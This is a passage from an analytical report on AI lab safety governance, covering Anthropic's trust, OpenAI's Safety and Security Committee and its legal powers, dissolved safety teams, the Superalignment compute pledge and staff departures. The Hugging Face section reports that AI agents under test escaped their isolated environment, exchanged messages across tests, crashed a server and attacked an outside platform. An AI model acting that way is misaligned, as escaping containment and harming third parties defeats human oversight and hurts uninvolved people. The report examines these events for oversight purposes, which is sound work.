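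There is no public case of the trust removing a director or openly opposing management. As with a committee that has never blocked a launch, that alone doesn't show weakness. The vacant seats are more informative. The trust could have filled Kreps's place without a dispute with anyone at Anthropic, yet it left itself without the board majority it was entitled to in the months before the most important change to the company's voting rules since its founding. Finding a good director takes time, particularly one with no conflicts of interest in an industry where every large company is a customer or a competitor. Even so, the delay suggests that the trustees didn't think they might urgently need their majority.

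### What to check in a trust like this

The first thing to look for is the full text of the agreement that creates the body and of every side contract that binds it. A company that has kept a way to take power back has a reason to publish only a summary, while one that has given real power away risks little more than embarrassment over details by publishing the full documents. Secrecy can also have innocent explanations, such as cautious lawyers, so publication is stronger evidence of a real transfer of power than secrecy is of a cosmetic one.

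From the text, an outsider can work out the smallest group that could override the body and ask what its members have in common. The percentage alone is misleading, because a threshold of 85% protects a trust well when the votes are spread over founders, staff and rival investors, but would be worthless if one shareholder owned 90% of them. The outsider also has to repeat the calculation whenever the company issues a new class of stock. Class F may have been the most important change to the trust since 2023, even though it didn't alter the trust's right to elect four directors.

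Enforcement is easier to overlook. If trustees neglected their mission, or the company withheld information they were entitled to, someone would need the legal right to complain and a reason to do so. The named enforcers of Anthropic's trust are the company and its larger stockholders. Adding a state attorney general, or an independent charity with no shares, as an enforcer would be a substantive improvement even if the trustees and their powers stayed the same.

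Dates are the simplest evidence to collect. An outsider can compare the day a trust gained the right to each seat with the day it filled the seat, and count the months in which its directors were a majority. Anthropic could also bar the board from approving certain decisions, such as a change to the safety policy or a new class of voting stock, while a trust seat is empty, so that a vacancy would delay the company's business rather than the trust's.

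## The power to stop a release: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, can halt a launch. Anthropic's trustees lack that power, though they can replace directors. The SSC started in May 2024 as an advisory panel that included Sam Altman, the chief executive. Less than four months later, Altman left and the committee gained a say over releases. In October 2025 OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would keep its powers, and in May 2026 its chair testified that it had used them.

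### How an advisory panel gained a veto

OpenAI's board formed the committee six months after the failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). The other five members were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and safety systems. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board. Because six of its nine original members were Altman or people who worked for him, it could give well-informed advice but was badly placed to stop something he wanted.

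The review led OpenAI to replace the committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced a new committee of four outside directors. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University would chair it, and D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone would stay on. Company leaders would brief them on safety tests before major releases. "Along with the full board", they could delay a release until OpenAI had addressed their concerns. In *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, Morris (2024) interpreted Altman's departure as a response to concerns about conflicts of interest.

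That was a real gain in independence, but the phrase about the full board left it unclear whether the committee could delay a launch alone, and Altman still sat on that board. The committee also lost its five employee members. Kolter was the only AI researcher left, and the committee had to rely on briefings for what its own members used to know.

The committee's future became uncertain in December 2024, when OpenAI proposed to turn its business into an ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC) and leave the nonprofit to do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Both attorneys general objected to the nonprofit losing control. They could intervene because state attorneys general supervise charities. In Delaware, the attorney general also represents a charity's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are all of humanity. OpenAI changed its plan, and the deal it reached in October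 2025 kept the committee inside a nonprofit that controls the new company.

| | May 2024 | September 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Four directors, including Altman, and five employees | Four outside directors | The same four, with a chair who may not be a director of the company |
| Authority | Recommend | Delay a release, "along with the full board" | Require safety measures, up to halting a release |
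| Legal basis | A board decision | A board resolution that OpenAI has not published | The same resolution, agreements with two states, and a contract between the nonprofit and the company |
| Who can enforce it | The board, and the states through general charity law | As before | Also the states, through specific written commitments |

*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Kolter said after the October 2025 deal that it largely confirmed powers the committee already had. That seems right about the committee's authority, since the change in who could stop a release came in September 2024. But the deal changed the legal basis of that power a good deal, making it harder to take away. Before the deal, the directors could have voted to turn the committee back into an advisory panel. If they tried that now, California could take them to court.

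### What the agreements require

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the fullest public text of the terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar terms.

On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not the stockholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the duty of an ordinary public benefit corporation's directors to balance competing interests.

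The rule is less strict than it sounds, because it restricts directors' reasons rather than the decisions they can reach. A director could sincerely believe that a fast release serves humanity, for example because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. It would be hard to prove in court that the director was thinking about the share price instead. The nonprofit also has a financial interest. It received about a quarter of the company and will get more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that this reward could bias the committee towards speed.

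The committee may require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's rules. It can therefore act on dangers the rules didn't anticipate. The nonprofit and the company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the committee only oversight of management's decisions, so an employee who read just the framework would underestimate the committee's power.

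The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit but not of the company. The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the information its directors regularly get. Within a year, the nonprofit also had to have a second director with no seat on the company's board. The company must supply the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

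California can enforce the agreement in the San Francisco Superior Court, but members of the public cannot. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before it makes material changes to the committee's authority, but the text does not give the attorney general a veto over them. The state could argue that any serious cut would break the promise that the committee "will continue to have" its powers. The nonprofit's control of the company also depends on a special class of stock, which the nonprofit's board may choose to give up.

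Stockholders can also push back by dismissing directors of the company, but this is a slow and difficult way to influence safety decisions. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, it takes a two-thirds vote of the stockholders, and no more than a third of the directors can be dismissed in any twelve months. The nonprofit held 26% of the stock after the restructuring and Microsoft 27%, according to Fortune (2026). If every share carried one vote, dismissing directors without the nonprofit's support would have taken about 90% of the remaining votes, which was impossible without Microsoft. The nonprofit would then choose the replacements.

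A quicker way is through the nonprofit's own board. Every company director also sits on that board, and together they make up a large majority of it. If they wanted a more accommodating committee chair, they could presumably vote Kolter out. The main obstacle is their legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general are most likely to enforce.

Whether the restructuring was a gain overall depends on what it is compared with. The committee is far better off than it would have been under the December 2024 plan, which gave the nonprofit no role in safety. But under the previous structure, the nonprofit controlled the whole business, and the mission took priority over profit in every decision. The mission now takes priority only on safety and security, which does not clearly include lobbying, for example. Compared with the previous structure, the nonprofit secured its power over safety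 and security but lost power over most of what OpenAI does.

### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

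Some evidence came out six months later, when Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the trial transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026), he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". Many other times, it had asked questions or wanted more data before its final review, which had also held up a model. He said the committee had met no pushback.

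Kolter's testimony is better evidence than any announcement, because he was under oath and delaying a launch hurts a company. The informal delays also fit a working committee, since product teams that know a review is coming have to answer its questions before they launch. The requests for more data suggest the same, since a committee that existed only on paper would have no reason to make them.

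But Kolter's account omits most of the details an outsider would need, including which models were involved, how long the delays lasted, and whether management had been ready to launch. He says the committee "requested" delays, although it has the power to order them. Management may not have pushed back because everyone knew the committee could insist, or because the committee only asked for delays that management didn't mind. A single case in which the committee stopped a launch Altman wanted would be stronger evidence of its power than a dozen requests that met no resistance.

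The dates are also missing. Both requests may have come before the October 2025 agreements, so we can't tell from them whether the agreements strengthened the committee. And Kolter was describing his own committee, at a trial where an account of effective nonprofit oversight would help OpenAI's defense.

The testimony also shows that the committee's public silence proves little about whether it has acted. For about a year and a half after Kolter took over, outsiders could not tell that the committee had done anything, and they found out only because a co-founder sued. OpenAI could easily fix this by publishing the number of delays each year, without naming the models.

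### The campaigners' audit

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had fought OpenAI's restructuring, published a point-by-point check of the company's compliance with the agreements. The authors work for two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. OpenAI had subpoenaed one of them, Nathan Calvin, at his home during the Musk case. They are committed critics without inside access, but they worked mostly from public documents and credited OpenAI where they found it had complied, including on the committee's power to halt releases.

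After following the deal closely for a year, they could confirm only five of its 20 commitments as met. They presumed that OpenAI was keeping another eight, mostly because nothing suggested otherwise. They rated three as potentially broken, and the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

The ratings vary in strength. The auditors thought the company might be breaking the rule that directors consider only the mission, and they cited the past year's safety incidents. Those incidents are a good reason to ask questions, but they don't show what the directors considered.

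Their point about staff is stronger. They found no public sign that anyone works for the committee full time. Its members are part-time directors, and most have demanding jobs elsewhere. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those it announced were for grantmaking and general operations. By September it still had no chief executive. In 2024 OpenAI promised the committee "regular engagement" with the company's safety teams. Those teams may help the committee, but they do the work it is supposed to check. Calvin said in 2025 that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee if it could hire staff. The nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what resources it needs, so it could insist on a staff.

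Three of the committee's four members at the time of the deal were also directors of the company. This overlap has some merit, since such directors know the company's plans and can act quickly. But a director who approves a launch date on one board and then reviews the launch's safety on the other is checking a decision they helped make. The agreements require yearly training on the two sets of duties, which seems a weak remedy.

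Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, noted when the deal was announced that Taylor, D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or stood to gain from its success. The company's board decides which directors are independent, and it classified all three as independent. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

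The public can't tell exactly what needs the committee's approval, because OpenAI has published neither the contract that contains the approval right nor the 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority. The right might cover only releases, or it might extend to training runs, the use of unreleased models inside the company, and military contracts. The agreement behind Anthropic's trust is also unpublished. California at least has a right to see OpenAI's contract, so one outsider with legal power should know its terms.

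Taylor's testimony at the Musk trial also troubled the auditors. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This was a fair enough answer to a question about research staff. But Taylor chairs both boards, and the nonprofit's authority over safety was the main thing the attorneys general had preserved. It is a little worrying that he didn't mention that authority, though one answer under questioning is weak evidence of how the board sees its job.

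### A second independent director, and an overdue question about the first report

On September 9, 2026, soon after the audit, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the committee and the board of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. The foundation said he would attend the company's board meetings only as a nonvoting observer. He also advises the US government's center for testing AI models, where he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

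His appointment appears to satisfy the requirement for a second director, about seven weeks before the deadline. Delaware asked for at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, who are not on the company's board, and Kolter and Christiano fit that description. California's wording is less clear, because it requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means in office when OpenAI signed, Christiano doesn't count, and an existing director should have left the company's board. The more natural reading is that it means in office at the deadline, which would include him, and Not For Private Gain had itself urged OpenAI to appoint somebody new.

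Which reading is correct matters in practice, because an existing director who gave up a seat on the company's board would have reduced the overlap, whereas Christiano's arrival leaves all the dual directors in place. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are still on the committee, they can outvote Christiano and Kolter three to two.

The choice of Christiano is more impressive than compliance with the term. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably small. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. If OpenAI had wanted a quiet committee, it could have met the deadline by appointing someone much less outspoken. Christiano also brings the technical knowledge that the committee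 lost when the employees left in 2024. If he resigned in protest, his departure would draw wide attention, which gives management a reason to take his objections seriously.

The timing of Christiano's appointment calls for some caution. OpenAI appointed him while it was under heavy criticism for its safety failures, and companies have a poor record of keeping promises they make under threat. Christiano wrote that he was not endorsing OpenAI by joining, and he asked people to judge it by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

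One such result would be the company's first public report on its progress towards the mission. The agreements require a report at least once a year, so the first is due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had published none by the time of the September audit, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. The agreements specify little about the report's contents, so a promotional report about grants might satisfy them. The auditors asked for details that would make it useful, such as when the committee had used its powers, what staff it had, and how it learned of safety incidents.

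### What the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because the incident did not involve a release, it is a hard test of a committee known mainly for its power over releases.

According to Not For Private Gain's reconstruction, OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In May a team noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages, but didn't understand what this meant. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to one of the tests and advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed the tests. OpenAI realized its models had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

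These decisions concerned safety and security, so the committee's authority probably covered them. That authority extends to how the company develops models as well as how it releases them. Someone has to bring the committee test results before a launch date, but nothing comparable forces staff to bring it a strange observation from an internal test. The committee's right to information doesn't solve this, because Kolter receives what the company's directors receive, and they can't pass on a warning that the staff haven't recognized.

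It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs. If nobody did, the committee had a veto but no way of knowing when to use it, and it would need its own investigators and a rule about which incidents staff must report. If it knew and let the tests continue, the problem would be its judgment rather than a lack of information. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation of the incident. The committee is suited to that job, but its own conduct is one of the things to investigate.

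The committee also depends on employees who are willing to bring it bad news. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter addressed partly to the committee, they wrote that the company's handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are describing their own case, and they deny having broken the company's rules. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, such fear would harm a committee without its own staff more than it would most committees.

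California sued OpenAI in November. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, named both the company and the nonprofit as defendants. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major lab has found, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

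The reported claims rest on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which also apply to companies that never signed an agreement with the state. The case therefore doesn't yet show whether the 2025 agreement is itself enforceable, but it does show that Bonta, one of the two officials who negotiated the committee's powers, is willing to go to court over OpenAI's safety. Musk's lawsuit made public the old directors' private messages and Kolter's two requests for delay. Bonta's could make public the committee's minutes and show how many of the 80 incidents its members had heard about before July.

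## What happens to the work when a safety team is dissolved

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee relies on the company's own safety teams to notice and report problems. Companies dissolve such teams fairly often. They usually move most of the people to other jobs and say the work will continue, which is sometimes true. An outsider who knows only that a team was dissolved can't tell whether the company has stopped the team's work or moved it elsewhere.

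### Five teams

Three well-documented cases come from OpenAI. The other two come from Microsoft and Meta, where the teams dealt more with everyday harms than with catastrophes.

| Team | Dissolved | Size | Task | Stated reason | Where people went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and society (Microsoft) | March 2023 | About 30 in 2020, about 7 at the end | Help product teams apply the company's AI principles | Product teams now have people for this | Most moved in 2022, the rest lost their jobs |
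| Responsible AI (Meta) | November 2023 | No figure given | Prevent harms from Meta's AI | Bring staff closer to core products | Mostly generative AI, some to AI infrastructure |
| Superalignment (OpenAI) | May 2024 | About 25 | Find ways to control AI much smarter than people | Make it part of broader research | Other teams |
| AGI Readiness (OpenAI) | October 2024 | No figure given | Advise on how ready OpenAI and the world are for advanced AI | None beyond its leader's departure | Economists to the chief economist, others to various teams |
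| Mission Alignment (OpenAI) | February 2026 | 6 or 7 | Explain and promote OpenAI's mission | Routine restructuring | Other teams |

Microsoft dissolved its ethics and society team in two steps. A reorganization in October 2022 cut the team to about seven people. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a recording of the meeting that followed, in which a vice president, John Montgomery, told the team that top executives wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". He said the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of its energy going into the product teams. Five months later, Microsoft laid off the remaining members.

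Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules. It also said it had increased the number of people in that office and in product teams who, "along with all of us at Microsoft", were accountable for its principles. We can't tell from this headcount claim who took over any particular task, such as writing memos about product risks. In 2022, the dissolved team had warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator could imitate living artists, and had proposed blocking their names from prompts. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool without the block, while Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the team's concerns.

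Meta announced its change on November 18, 2023, the day after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. According to Reuters (2023), the staff would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts" on responsible AI. That claim is hard to check because almost anything could count as a relevant effort.

Alignment is the task of making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI's Superalignment team was supposed to work out how to do this for future systems too clever for people to supervise. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced their departures in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI then reassigned the other members. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research.

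OpenAI kept working on alignment after it dissolved the Superalignment team. By early 2026 it had a blog for alignment research and was advertising jobs on an Alignment team. But Superalignment also had a deadline of July 2027 for solving the main technical problems. When Filan (2023) asked Leike what would happen if the team failed, in the interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike answered that "we have to tell the public". No team is now clearly responsible for telling the public if that goal is missed.

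AGI Readiness advised OpenAI's executives and board on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people. Its leader, Miles Brundage, wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that the economists, until recently part of his team, would report to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. Other teams would absorb everyone else, and some projects would go to Mission Alignment, which Joshua Achiam was then building.

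The economists therefore got a senior boss who worked mainly on their subject. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on the risks of AGI, testified in 2026 that she left because she saw no other job at OpenAI focused on the work she wanted to do, although staff could look for one (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Any projects that reached Mission Alignment had to move again 16 months later, when OpenAI dissolved that team too.

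### Was Mission Alignment a safety team?

Several reports treated the end of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team as the loss of another safety team. The Next Web called the team Superalignment's successor, and Çıtak (2026) ran under the headline *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*.

The similar names probably caused some of this confusion. Superalignment worked on aligning AI with human intentions, while Mission Alignment worked on keeping OpenAI in line with its mission, mostly by explaining it to employees and the public. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says that OpenAI created the team to promote the mission, and OpenAI described it as a support function. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* instead describes the team's work by quoting a job advertisement for the Alignment team, which seems to be a different group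 that does technical research.

Mission Alignment had six or seven people and no known role in testing models, and nothing public suggests that it could review, delay or block a release. Closing it therefore probably changed no launch decision. It was at most a small team with some safety work, and the best reason to call it a safety team is that it was due to inherit projects from AGI Readiness.

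It's less clear what happened to the inherited projects. OpenAI said the members would do similar work in their new roles. But Achiam said the team's research was "wrapping up", according to Tech Brew (2026). He became OpenAI's "chief futurist", a job studying how the world will respond to AGI, and had left the company by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

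### The promise of 20%

Of the five teams, only Superalignment came with a public promise of resources. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over four years. Compute is computing power, which for AI mostly means time on specialized chips.

OpenAI had pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team. Leike told Filan that "secured" covered everything OpenAI had or had ordered. He thought the pledge was the largest investment in alignment anyone had made, and possibly larger than all the others combined. The share was meant to be big enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but small enough for the company to keep training leading models.

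OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let researchers request more in between, but these sources said executives routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

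It is still hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody defined it well enough. One source told Kahn that the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20%, and listed several possibilities. Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The table shows how much the company would have to provide under three of those possibilities.

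| Reading of the promise | First year | All four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 units | 80 units |
| 5% every year | 5 units | 20 units |
| 1% a year for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1 unit | 20 units |

A company that delivered one unit in the first year would have badly broken the promise on the first reading but kept it on the third, which would have given OpenAI until 2027 to deliver the compute. The third reading is a weak defense, because a company planning to deliver most of the compute later could have told the team so and had little reason to refuse small requests in the meantime.

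The promise was also for a fixed amount of computing power, 20% of OpenAI's 2023 total, which would be only 2% of the new total if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold. Filan asked whether alignment would keep the same share as new chips arrived, and Leike answered that it depended on how things went.

In a July 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honor the commitment. OpenAI replied that it would. According to NDTV, Altman then described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company".

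The 2023 announcement partly supports this, because it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But the compute was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and the announcement described the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate work already under way. Altman's wording seems to cover both. If OpenAI can count the compute it uses to make ChatGPT refuse dangerous requests, it can meet much of the promise with work it would have done anyway.

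Despite these faults, outsiders could learn more from the promise than from the team's name. A lab gives up nothing by keeping a name, but a chip running an alignment experiment can't also run a product. Superalignment kept its name until May 2024, so anyone relying on the name would have dated the team's trouble getting computing power at least several months too late. Most of Kahn's sources said the trouble had become worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI and the team lost the one person with enough influence to win budget arguments. Another said it went back to the beginning.

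Outsiders couldn't track the computing power either, until people leaked information about it. That made the pledge harder to check than the share buybacks Westphal and Zajac studied. A lab could make its pledge verifiable by stating the amount in chip-hours, how much is due each year, which work qualifies, and who outside the safety team will check. It would not need to reveal what the researchers did with the chips.

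### The case for spreading safety staff through the company

The companies' argument for dissolving a central team is stronger than it usually looks given when they make it. Months before launch, developers pick training data and decide what to reward, and in doing so they make many of the choices that determine whether a model is safe. A reviewer from another department sees the result only once it is expensive to change. A safety researcher who sits with the developers can object when someone proposes a bad idea, and may be able to write a better version.

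Leike himself supplied some of the strongest evidence for this. OpenAI's earlier alignment team had two halves, one of which worked on the company's current models. After ChatGPT became popular, that work moved to other teams and grew to many times its former staff, probably more than a hundred people and perhaps hundreds. Leike told Filan that the alignment team "was never the place to do it". The other half stayed separate as Superalignment and had to plead for chips.

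Being separate didn't give Microsoft's team much influence either. Its researchers foresaw the problem with artists' styles and proposed specific fixes, but by their account the company adopted neither of the two main ones. An engineer on the Bing team with the same worry might have added the filter as part of their ordinary work. Someone who sits beside the engineers every day can also more easily keep up the personal contacts that mattered so much to the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed.

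When a central team handles safety, other developers may also see it as that team's job and stop thinking about it. Safety researchers who rarely work with the newest models may spend years on methods that fail on them. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman argued for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing of models in development. OpenAI made a related argument in July 2026, when it merged safety and research teams.

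### The case for a separate team

An embedded safety researcher who works for the head of a product may depend on that person for pay and promotion. If the product is late, asking for another month of tests means asking that manager to miss a target. This is a clear conflict of interest, although the evidence from banks about whom a risk officer should report to is thin.

Product teams can also easily divert embedded staff to other work. Suppose a researcher joins a product team to study whether future models might deceive their testers. Then, two weeks before launch, the current model starts giving users wrong medical advice. Fixing that is urgent and useful, so the researcher helps. Another urgent problem comes up the next month, and after a year the research on deception hasn't started, although nobody decided to cancel it.

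This matters most for work like Superalignment's. A product team has commercial reasons to make today's chatbot follow instructions, and Leike's hundred or more people show that it will staff that work, but it has little reason to study a danger that no current customer faces. The success of the half that spread out is therefore weak evidence of how the other half would have done.

Some tasks also belong to no single product. A former member of Microsoft's team told Platformer that people would read the company's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The central team worked out how they applied, and could use what it learned from one product on the next. If each product team does this alone, several may repeat the same mistake.

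When a company gives speed as the reason for moving safety staff into product teams, as Montgomery did, it's fair to doubt that the staff will be free to slow those teams down.

A separate safety team does not solve every problem. Leike said Superalignment was poorly placed to audit OpenAI's models because it was part of OpenAI. Improving the safety of current models probably goes better inside the teams that build them, but research on future dangers and the right to object to a launch need protection from those teams' deadlines. A lab can do both by seating safety researchers with developers while a head of safety, who doesn't report to the head of product, sets their pay and priorities.

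### Telling integration from dispersal

In a hypothetical lab, a team of twelve tests whether models hide dangerous abilities. The team runs three kinds of test, and no model ships without the team leader's signature. The lab then dissolves the team and sends the twelve people to four product teams.

If this is integration, the lab can immediately say who is now responsible for each kind of test. A named person still has to sign before a launch and can refuse without asking the head of product. The twelve have a fixed part of their week for the tests, which their managers can't give to other work without a senior person's agreement. A year later, reports on new models still include the results in about the same detail, and perhaps more of them because the testers now get earlier access.

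If the lab disperses the team, it announces that safety is everybody's responsibility. The launch procedure no longer requires a safety sign-off, or the sign-off belongs to someone responsible for delivering the launch. The former members test models when they have time. The next report covers two kinds of test, and the one after that covers only one. By then, several of the twelve former members have left and nobody has replaced them.

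Outsiders can check the owners' names and the signature within weeks. Publications take longer and are an imperfect guide, because a lab may keep useful results secret or publish a backlog of old work. Protected time is nearly invisible from outside, although job advertisements give a hint. A lab advertising for a safety researcher on a product team should state how much of the job is safety research.

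The five real cases mostly lack this information. The economists from AGI Readiness come closest to integration, because they had a named head who worked in their field. Alignment research at OpenAI still had a team and a place to publish almost two years after Superalignment ended, which is better than dispersal, but its leadership changed quickly. John Schulman, the co-founder who led alignment after Leike, left for Anthropic in August 2024. Microsoft and Meta said where people went or how many there were, but not who could now object to a product.

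None of the five teams is known to have had a veto over releases. Dissolving them could still mean losing research, advice and attention to problems that no product team needed to solve, and these losses take longer to show up than the removal of a veto.

### What departures can tell us

People who leave are often the only source on what happened inside. Without Leike's posts and Kahn's anonymous sources, Superalignment would look like a team that did a year of research and then merged with neighboring teams. But a resignation is evidence about the structure of safety governance only if the reasons for it involve that structure.

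Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The claim about compute is specific, and five of Kahn's sources supported it. The claim about products is a more general judgment, and the leader of any team may think that their work deserves higher priority. Leike made both claims while OpenAI's exit terms still threatened the finances of employees who criticized it.

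Brundage's departure is much weaker evidence, although his team's dissolution made it look similar. He wrote that he wanted to be independent, to publish more freely and to work on problems affecting the whole industry. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, but added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. He also described recent additions to the board as steps in the right direction and recommended working at the company. He may have been polite because he hoped to keep influencing OpenAI, but that possibility isn't evidence that he had a hidden complaint.

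David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's opinion deserves attention because his job gave him a good view of what the company tested and what it told the public. A broken culture could mean that executives overruled safety staff, that the staff no longer raised objections, or that everyone was exhausted, and each of these problems would call for different reforms.

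In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic that month, had warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Because the two companies have very different structures, a criticism that applies equally to both is mainly about the industry's pace and doesn't help judge whether Anthropic's trust or its Responsible Scaling Officer has real power.

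Some resignations are unrelated to the dissolution of a safety team. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, left on principle in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Safety researchers also leave for better pay, a professorship or a company of their own.

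Counting departures doesn't distinguish between these reasons. In August 2024, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left. That is a large loss of knowledge, whatever the cause. But Kokotajlo could not say why everyone had left, and he had himself resigned because he no longer trusted the company's leaders.

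The people we hear from are also unusual in ways that make a lab look worse than it is. Safety teams attract people who were worried about AI before they joined, and the most worried may be the quickest to leave. Journalists quote those who are angry, while a researcher who moves to a product team and likes it has no reason to announce it.

Fear of losing money can keep people who leave from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that was most of their pay. After the news site Vox reported the terms, Altman said that he had been unaware of the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity.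 NDTV reported that the company later told the senators it would not enforce the agreements, except where both sides had promised not to criticize each other.

OpenAI didn't carry out its threat, but departing employees couldn't have known that it wouldn't, so the threat could still keep them quiet. The silence of those who left before May 2024 is therefore weak evidence that they were content. Those who did speak were either unusually alarmed or unusually willing to risk the money. Kokotajlo refused to sign, which makes his criticism more credible than the same words from someone with nothing to lose, though he could be sincere and still be wrong about the facts.

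Suppose that two labs each lose ten safety researchers in a year, and that one of the ten at each lab criticizes it in public. At the first lab, eight of the ten left because they were alarmed, but seven of them kept quiet to protect their equity. At the second, only the critic was alarmed. An outsider reading the news would see the same thing in both cases.

Ending the non-disparagement terms made later silence somewhat more informative. Former staff still aren't free to say everything, because they have duties of confidentiality, may own stock whose value depends on the company's reputation, and may want another job in a small industry. If a departing employee says what was decided, when, and by whom, others can confirm or deny it. After a lab dissolves a team, the most useful thing a former member could disclose is probably a list of the team's projects, so that outsiders could ask who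 is working on each one now.

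## Outside boards, advisory councils and reviewers

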